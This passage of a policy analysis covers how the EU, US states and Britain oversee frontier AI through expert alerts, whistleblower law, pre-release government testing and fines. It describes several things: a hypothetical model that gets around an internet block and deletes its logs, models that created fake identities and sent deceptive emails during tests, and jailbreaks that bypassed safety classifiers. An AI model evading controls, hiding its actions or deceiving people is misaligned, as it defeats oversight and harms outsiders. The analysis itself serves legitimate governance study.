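Outside experts on the Scientific Panel can also tell the Commission what to investigate. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026, for renewable two-year terms. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and specialists in model testing and cybersecurity.

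The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. Under Article 90 of the Act, reproduced in *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the panel can send one when it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground lets the panel prompt the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold.

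An alert must describe the facts, give reasons and have the support of a majority of the panel's 60 members, which means at least 31. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it, according to Springlex (2025), a website that reproduces EU legislation. The office may request information, start evaluating the model, order the company to act, or close the alert without acting. If it asks the panel for more evidence, the two weeks begin when that evidence arrives.

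Experts who suspect a danger will often lack the documents to demonstrate it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the member leading a task for the expert panel ask the European Commission to request information from a provider, if at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, support it. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse if it foresees a risk to data security. Only the members working on the task may read the reply.

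These steps protect trade secrets, but they are slow for a part-time panel. If a new model seemed dangerous on the day of its release, the experts would need 20 supporters to seek documents and 31 votes to issue an alert, which the AI Office could then take up to two weeks to process. However, the panel can vote on suspicion alone, without obtaining documents first, and the AI Office can act without an alert.

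Members' independence is another difficulty. They may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their judgment, and they must publish declarations of interest. But much of the expertise on frontier models is in small organisations that test the models by agreement with the developers. A strict reading of the rule would exclude some of the best-informed people, but a loose reading would allow them to judge companies that are their clients.

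The European Commission called the panel to a special meeting on October 9, 2026, within months of the panel's appointment. The agenda covered incidents inside companies in which developers had lost control of models, and whether people can still monitor what models do.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about an incident that a company has wrongly decided not to report. SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, or punish them for doing so.

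The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The second ground covers dangerous decisions that break no law. Staff outside the safety teams can report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but SB 53 does not protect them if they report a danger that involves no violation.

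Legislators removed contractors from the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave no fuller reason, but it noted that outside testers and auditors therefore have no protection under SB 53. This is a serious gap because developers pay outsiders specifically to look for dangers, and can end a contract more easily than they can dismiss an employee.

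Industry groups opposed the whole whistleblower chapter. They argued that existing law already protected employees who report illegal conduct, and that "specific and substantial danger" is too subjective a standard for research, where experts often disagree about risk. The phrase is open to dispute, but a rule that protected only reports of illegal conduct would exclude most warnings about a new technology, because legislators have written few rules for it.

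Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates and brief officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief, such as pausing a dismissal, which stays in force while the company appeals.

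Illinois copied the protection but not these rules for lawsuits. The act, as passed by the Illinois General Assembly, creates no private right to sue, so a dismissed employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter, but the state's labour law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law covers many independent contractors, so an outside tester may be better protected in New York than in California.

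The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers a wider group, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The AI Office opened a secure reporting channel in November 2025, where people can send evidence anonymously in any official EU language. For the first eight months, their reports were confidential, but the directive did not protect them from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

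The directive protects people who report breaches of law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. Article 55's broad duty to mitigate systemic risk reduces this problem, because a company that ignores a serious danger is probably in breach of that duty. A harder problem is that the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer fired in San Francisco would struggle to use it.

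Britain has no special whistleblowing rules for AI, but the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that their report is in the public interest and reveals a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety, among other things. It covers agency workers and some contractors, and overrides confidentiality agreements that would prevent such a report. The danger need not be illegal, which is useful because Britain has no frontier AI statute. The law most readily protects reports to the employer or to a regulator on an official list. A worker who reported to UK AISI, which has no regulatory powers, might have to meet the stricter conditions for reports to outsiders.

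### An escape that injures nobody

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased frontier model internally to write software. On Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer finds that the model got around a block on its internet access, downloaded a tool for its task, and deleted the log entries that recorded this. The model injured nobody and damaged nothing, and its weights stayed inside the company.

In California, the event could qualify only as deception by a model. Deleting the logs is good evidence of deception, and the model did it during ordinary work, not in a test designed to provoke deception. The developer must then decide whether the event demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could argue that a hidden download falls far short of a disaster with more than 50 casualties. A safety researcher might reply that a model able to hide a download can hide something worse. The developer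 makes this decision first, and state officials don't know that it is being made.

If the developer decides that the event qualifies, it must tell the Office of Emergency Services by March 16. In New York and Illinois, a report would be due within 72 hours of the company having enough facts to believe the event qualifies, so the deadline could be as early as March 4. If the developer decides that the event does not qualify, the event might appear in its next confidential summary of internal risks. California would tell the public nothing until its annual report in January 2028, which would not name the company.

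The EU would probably not require an incident report, because the event caused none of the listed harms. The Act's exemption for research might also cover some of the work. A signatory to the code might still have to revise the model report it gives the AI Office, since the code treats a near miss as a possible reason to reconsider whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Commission could request information, but only if it had heard about the event.

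In Britain, the developer would not have to tell anyone that the model had escaped. UK AISI might learn of the escape through its voluntary agreement with the company. If the model had exposed personal data, privacy law would normally give the company 72 hours to report the breach to the Information Commissioner, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk.

Small changes to the facts would change who has to know:

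| What the model did | California | European Union, for a signatory | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped and deleted its logs | Office of Emergency Services by March 16, if the developer finds materially increased catastrophic risk | No incident report; perhaps a revised model report to the AI Office | Nobody |
| Escaped but left its logs intact and deceived nobody | No incident report; perhaps a mention in the next internal-use summary | The same | Nobody |
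| Escaped, deleted its logs and copied its weights to an outside server | The same test and deadline as for deleting its logs | AI Office by March 6, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Nobody |

If the developer said nothing, the engineer might be the only person able to alert the authorities. SB 53 would protect a member of the company's safety staff in California who went to the Attorney General, provided she had reasonable cause to believe that the danger was substantial or that the company had broken the law by not reporting it. An outside tester who found the same deleted logs could also report them, but SB 53 would not stop the developer from ending the tester's contract.

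## How governments get to test models before release

Officials who can test a model themselves can look for dangers that its developer missed or left out of its reports. In Britain and the United States, government testers get access to an unreleased frontier model only if its developer agrees. The European Commission can demand access when it is investigating a particular model and fine a company that refuses, but developers do not have to hand over every new model before release.

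### Access by agreement in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models dates back to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. The agreement was not legally binding, but the institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, had started testing unreleased models by early 2024. It evaluated 16 models in its first year and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that worked with it. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, but that total includes some that were already public, which it can test without special permission.

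The institute chooses which models to ask for, and in its first year it concentrated on those it expected to reveal most about the frontier. The developer then decides whether to give access, when, and how much. With an ordinary user's access, testers can only type requests and read the answers. Deeper access might include a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, or the company's internal notes on how its safeguards work. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given UK AISI both for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse. Testers need the version that does not refuse because a refusal shows them little about what the model could do for a criminal who got past it.

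The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists the main subjects of the tests: cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence over people. Testers measure abilities by setting tasks and comparing the model's results with those of human experts. They measure safeguards by attacking the model and recording how long it takes to get a forbidden answer. The institute also checks whether models act against their users' intentions. In November 2025 it published results for three of Anthropic's Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

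Such publications were unusual at the time. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that before that report, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. In May 2024 it published test results for five public models but did not name them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave a fuller public account covering two years of testing. The institute found that AI performance was doubling every eight months in some areas. Models completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

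Safeguards had improved too. The testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question. They took about ten minutes to find one for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. But the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tried, and protection varied between companies. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in even the best-defended systems.

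Keeping some results private makes sense because a detailed account of a working jailbreak also shows readers how to carry it out. But it means outsiders usually can't tell which company had a problem or whether the company fixed it.

### Safeguards that changed and a model that came late

The best-documented fixes date from 2025. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* introduced accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI of what government testers had found. Anthropic had given British and American officials early versions of its classifiers, which are separate AI programs that read a conversation and block dangerous exchanges. The testers found they could get past a classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic fixed the flaw.

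They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards in response to stop that whole class of attack. OpenAI said UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that it had changed its software, enforcement policies and classifier training as a result.

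The companies and the institute both benefit from appearing to cooperate successfully, so their accounts are not neutral. The accounts are still good evidence that testing changed something, because Anthropic described specific failures in its own product, which a company has little reason to invent. But American testers worked on the same classifiers, so the public accounts do not show how much of the change came from British testing.

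Other developers have been slow to give the institute access to their models before release. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given it anything close to such access. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and Time magazine reported that August that UK AISI had received the model only after the public did. UK AISI had no power to get earlier access. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking an international safety pledge, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

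Giving testers deep access also creates risks for outsiders. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off important safeguards. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). They created fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sent deceptive emails. The institute is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring. A government that wants a legal right to run such tests will also need rules for its own laboratories.

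### CAISI's agreements in the United States

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to test them. The Trump administration renamed the body in June 2025 and shifted its focus to national security, but kept the agreements.

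Its first published pre-release tests, in late 2024, were joint exercises with the British institute on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Such work can help developers fix security flaws. In 2025, CAISI found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the AI itself could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

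CAISI can test a model without an agreement with its developer if the developer publishes the weights. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, after downloading their weights and running them on its own machines. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as comparable American agents to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Anyone could already download the models by then, so CAISI could use the findings to warn users but not to delay the release.

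The agreements also do not let CAISI stop a release, so a company can receive the test results and still launch as planned.

### Executive Order 14409

By spring 2026, the Trump administration wanted earlier and more regular access to models that are good at hacking. The president planned to sign an order on May 21 in front of technology executives, then cancelled the event. He told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026).

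He signed a revised order on June 2. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable changes from the May draft. The final order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, down from up to 90 in the draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The order also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult, which gives Commerce, CAISI's parent department, an advisory role but not the leading one.

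The White House text sets out a process with four main steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, which is a secret set of tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
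3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on October 1. Under the order, the government could receive it as early as September 1. The public release would come later, on a date the developer chooses. The order allows up to 30 days of early government access but sets no minimum, so a developer that handed over its model on September 29 would also be taking part.

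Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking the order. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon could fall outside the process.

Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes some sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. But Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises technology companies, points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models will meet the secret criteria, and that the public cannot comment on those criteria as it can on ordinary federal standards. The firm also warns that foreign developers may face objections at home if they submit models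 to an American spy agency.

It also warns that participation may not stay voluntary. Once most large developers take part, a company that stays out may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation. The export order against Anthropic added to that pressure ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

### The framework the public cannot read

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. They finished on schedule by August 1, according to a White House official cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On August 4 the administration briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but did not release the text.

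The administration gave no clear reason for withholding its evaluation framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether officials were protecting national security, avoiding comments from outside experts or acting for some other reason. National security would justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the threshold. It is a much weaker reason for hiding which kinds of model the process covers, which agencies run it, or how a company can challenge a mistake.

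The public knows about the framework only through leaks. According to Nolan, it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define either of the last two conditions. Officials from several parts of the administration will review the models in high-security environments that log all access. The company's own staff may also face limits on using the model during the review. If so, the framework would cover internal use, which most American testing rules do not.

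Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to ready for launch as possible. That improves the test, because an early version can lack abilities or safeguards that the final one will have. It also means that testers find any problems after the company has scheduled its launch, when it has the most to lose from a delay.

Four quite different critics objected to the secrecy or to the arrangement behind it:

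- Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook to protect the public does not work if only technology companies have read it.
- Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.
- Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge, where the public could see and question its decisions.
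- Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and rejected the idea of secret, voluntary rules for so important a technology.

Smaller developers complain that they cannot easily decide whether to join a scheme they have not seen, and some fear that customers will come to prefer models that appear to have the government's approval. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, so their developers avoid a review but cannot get that apparent approval either. The omission also excludes the Chinese models that most worry US officials, although a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over those anyway.

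### The September accord

On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

Zuckerberg was the pledge's main author. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that he began thinking about it during a state dinner the week before. He circulated a draft before the signing, and Huang helped gather support for it. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

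The accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, the company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure the model does not break into other systems. An internal team then checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

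None of the four layers gives a government tester access to a model, and the accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord's text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

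Critics doubted that self-policing would be enough. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called for legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. But Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before, which makes the accord's effect hard to measure.

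It had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they set:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
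| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. By early January, journalists can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work, and each company will write its own minimum standards. Four weeks is also very little time to find a qualified auditor and agree on what it may see.

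State law could give the accord some legal force. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to keep these promises if it writes them into the safety framework it publishes under that law, but the accord doesn't require companies to include them there.

### The European Commission's right of access

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission the right to examine a general-purpose model even if its developer objects, a right that British and American testers lack. The AI Office can use it when the company's documents and answers have not been enough to show whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

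The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) took effect on August 10, 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. When the Commission demands access to a model, its decision must specify how the company must provide that access and by when. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, so that a company can't comply by offering one too slow for thousands of tests.

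The Commission's access may include the source code, the weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it is working. The Commission can ask for all the access that the company's own employees have, and more. It can also make the company turn off logs that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the developer could read the testers' questions and work out what the Commission suspected.

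Independent experts may do the testing on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can select them through an open call, keep a standing list of approved experts, use its normal procurement procedure, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. The standing list and the panel should save time in an emergency because neither requires a new selection procedure.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider any contract with the developer concerned, or with another developer, in at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. The company can object to an expert if it gives reasons, and the Commission can end the appointment if it finds serious grounds.

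Article 92 is less useful before a release. A developer does not have to submit a model and wait before releasing it, and the Commission needs a reason to examine a particular model. A company that has not yet put a model on the EU market could also argue that the Act's research exemption applies. Signatories to the code of practice send a model report before release. This might give the Commission grounds to ask questions early, but the report contains the company's own account of its tests.

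No evaluation under Article 92 had become public by early December 2026, four months after the power took effect. The Commission does not have to announce evaluations, so it may have started one privately. The rules set out how much access the Commission can demand, but it is not yet known whether it can get that access quickly from an unwilling company or find something the company missed.

### Agreements compared with a legal right

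| Arrangement | Who tests | When | Can the developer refuse? | Must it act on the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The institute's staff | Before or after release, as agreed | Yes | No |
| CAISI | The centre's staff | Before or after release, as agreed | Yes | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Officials from several agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Yes | No |
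| September accord | An auditor the developer hires | No date for finishing | Yes, without penalty | Promised, without penalty |
| EU, Article 92 | The Commission or experts it appoints | During an investigation | No; it risks a fine | Yes, if the Commission orders it |

Agreements are faster to set up than legal powers. UK AISI was testing unreleased models within about three months of the Bletchley summit, while the European Commission could not enforce a demand for access until 33 months after it. Agreements have also given testers much more access than ordinary customers get. A company can let testers see its weaknesses if it expects a private report and a chance to fix its product, but under investigation it would probably have its lawyers check every answer.

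The AI Security Institute says developers keep working with it because its evaluations are rigorous, reproducible and based on real risks. That is plausible, as the companies get free help from experts they would otherwise have to hire. But the institute also depends on the companies for access to future models. If it published a harsh result or urged a government to delay a launch, the next developer might be less willing to cooperate. The institute's published pages cannot show whether this dependence has ever softened its conclusions.

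The slow start of 2024 and Google's late handover in 2025 support the objection that companies can refuse testing or choose its timing. Whether companies ignore results is harder to judge, because testers keep most findings private. In the known successes, the developer wanted the fix as much as the government did. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gains anything from a flaw that lets an attacker hijack its product, and OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent in a day.

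The harder case is a test that, a few days before an expensive launch, finds a danger the company cannot fix quickly. No developer is publicly known to have held back a frontier model because a voluntary government test went badly. When American officials wanted Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, they used an export order rather than relying on an agreement. They then worked with the company on its security before the models returned, as Forlini describes.

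Agreements therefore work well for finding flaws but poorly for settling disputes over whether to release a model. A legal right to test could exist alongside them. A statute could require developers to give government testers a fixed period, say three weeks, with each new frontier model. The release would go ahead on time if the testers found nothing serious or failed to finish. Companies and testers could still agree on the details privately, but developers could no longer skip the test, and the government could not delay a release indefinitely by testing slowly.

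## Fines, orders and the staff to enforce them

The European Commission can fine a frontier developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. California's Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. A fine deters a company only if it thinks it might have to pay, and the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office had just over 40 people in mid-2026. No frontier developer is publicly known to have paid a penalty under any of the frontier laws.

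### Fines and orders in the European Union

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives four grounds for fining the provider of a general-purpose model:

- It breaks the AI Act's rules for such models.
- It ignores a request for information, or its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.
- It refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.
- It disobeys an order to correct a problem or withdraw a model.

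The maximum fine for all four is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such exception, so a company can be fined as much for hiding a bad test result as for never running the test.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. It lets the Commission punish a start-up that has an advanced model and almost no sales. The same start-up would owe nothing under the main penalty clauses of the three state laws.

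To fine a company, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that tested its model carefully and still missed a danger should avoid a fine, although the Commission could order it to fix the problem. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission must also consider commitments the company made under the code of practice. Other EU laws allow larger fines. Christoph puts the maximum at 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and 4% under the EU's privacy law.

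According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can order a provider to meet its documentation duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these orders requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined. Before ordering a company to reduce a risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". Under the clause on withdrawal, the measure need only be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the Act therefore requires less for withdrawal, the harshest order, than for risk reduction, though a court would still expect good evidence because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

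During a structured dialogue, a company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle without a formal finding that they broke the law. Settlements save time for a small office, but other developers learn less from them about what the law requires.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs access to models, also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case if a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It can keep the model off the market if the evidence points to a breach at first sight (a prima facie finding). This is the closest EU law comes to a power to block a release. A company might challenge the power in court, because the AI Act's chapter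 on general-purpose models does not mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 of the Act already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly.

### Penalties in the American states and Britain

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue.

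New York and Illinois use the same four grounds and also allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, but they allow up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois adds a fifth ground, failing to have the annual audit. When the governor signed the Illinois law, state Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

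None of the three laws specifies how to count violations. Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, then skips the test for five models. A prosecutor would argue that the company committed five violations, while the company would argue that it committed only one because it made one decision and broke one promise. The total fine could differ by a factor of five or more, and no court has ruled on this.

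Two state agencies can also impose small penalties without going to court. New York's Department of Financial Services can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or for leaving false information uncorrected. The Illinois General Assembly gave the state's emergency management agency the same power. A developer that never filed would owe $365,000 a year in each state, plus its unpaid share of the agency's costs.

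The state frontier laws do not explicitly give any official the power to take a model off the market. A state's lawyers could use older consumer protection laws to ask a court to stop unlawful conduct.

UK AISI cannot fine developers or give them orders. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the Information Commissioner can fine it up to 4% for breaching privacy law. Both maximums are higher than the AI Act's. But neither regulator could punish a developer just for not testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

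| Authority | Maximum penalty under the frontier law | Can it order changes to a model or its withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| California Attorney General | $1 million per violation | No explicit power |
| New York Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No explicit power |
| Illinois Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No explicit power |
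| UK AISI | None | No |

### An EU case from opening to fine

The AI Office describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool and may use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies.

If such talks leave officials suspecting that a developer released a model without adequate cybersecurity tests, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model before it formally opens a case, so it may do most of the investigation at this stage. It then opens proceedings and, if it still believes that the developer broke the law, sends the company preliminary findings that set out the accusations and the evidence.

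The company can see the Commission's file only after that. It receives every document the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest without redactions, but they may not show it to the company. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it, the Commission must be told promptly. These precautions make sense because a file on one developer could contain another developer's test results or details of how its safeguards work.

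The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing. An earlier version of the regulation allowed as few as 14, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The reply can run to 50 pages, not counting annexes of supporting evidence. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing. Three weeks is short for answering a technical case built on months of tests, but the company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline.

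After reading the reply, the Commission either imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case, except that the Commission must impose a fine within five years of the day the violation ended. Each formal step, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten. If a developer stopped breaking the rules on March 1, 2027, the Commission would have until March 1, 2032. If it sent a request for information on March 1, 2030, it would have until March 1, 2035, and further requests could extend that to March 1, 2037 at the latest. Time spent in the EU courts does not count toward either limit.

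Christoph considers the Digital Services Act the closest guide to how fast the Commission might move. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023, four months after the relevant duties began, and fined it €120 million in December 2025. If a frontier AI case opened in January 2027 and took as long, it would end in January 2029. At the recent pace of releases, the developer would have launched another five to twelve models by then.

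The company can then challenge the fine in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The courts can review every Commission decision under the AI Act, including an order to withdraw a model, according to the Act's recital 169, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page. Under the EU treaties, a challenge doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so the model would stay off the market unless a judge ruled otherwise. A final judgment can take much longer than the original case. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's highest court gave the final ruling in September 2024.

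### When a fine deters

A company that weighs only money compares the cost of a safety practice with the penalty it can expect for skipping it. It complies when

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > cost of complying.

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum EU fine of 3% of that revenue, or $1.5 billion. If its testing programme costs $20 million, it would expect to save money by complying whenever it puts the chance of that fine above about 1.3% ($20 million divided by $1.5 billion). A single $1 million penalty wouldn't deter it, because even if the penalty were certain, the developer would save $19 million by skipping the tests.

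| Penalty | Chance above which complying is cheaper |
|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine, $1.5 billion | 1.3% |
| A tenth of the maximum, $150 million | 13% |
| One later violation in New York or Illinois, $3 million | Never |
| One violation in California, $1 million | Never |

The second row is more realistic than the first, because regulators seldom impose the maximum. The fine against X was roughly $140 million, and one that size would deter the developer only if it thought its chance of being fined was above 14%.

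Delay weakens the threat of a fine only modestly. If the company discounts future money by 10% a year, a $1.5 billion fine four years away is equivalent to about $1 billion today, and the chance of being fined that would deter it rises from 1.3% to 2%.

The result depends much more on what compliance costs. If tests found a danger, the safe course might be to delay the launch by a month. The developer earns about $4.2 billion a month. If the delay cost it a tenth of that, or $417 million, even the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of being fined were above 28%. Fines are therefore better at getting companies to run tests than at getting them to act on a bad result just before a launch.

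Repeated violations increase the fines in the American states, but not by much. Suppose a developer breaks the same promise with four models, and all three states win the maximum fine for each. It would owe $3 million for the first model and $7 million for each of the others, or $24 million in total. If the promised tests cost $20 million per model, skipping them would have saved it $80 million.

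Orders can cost companies more than fines do. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU and lost all of that for two months because it had to withdraw its main model, it would forgo about $1.7 billion, more than the maximum fine. In practice it could offer European customers an older model and lose less. An order also removes the reason for breaking the rule, because the company can't keep selling the model it released too early.

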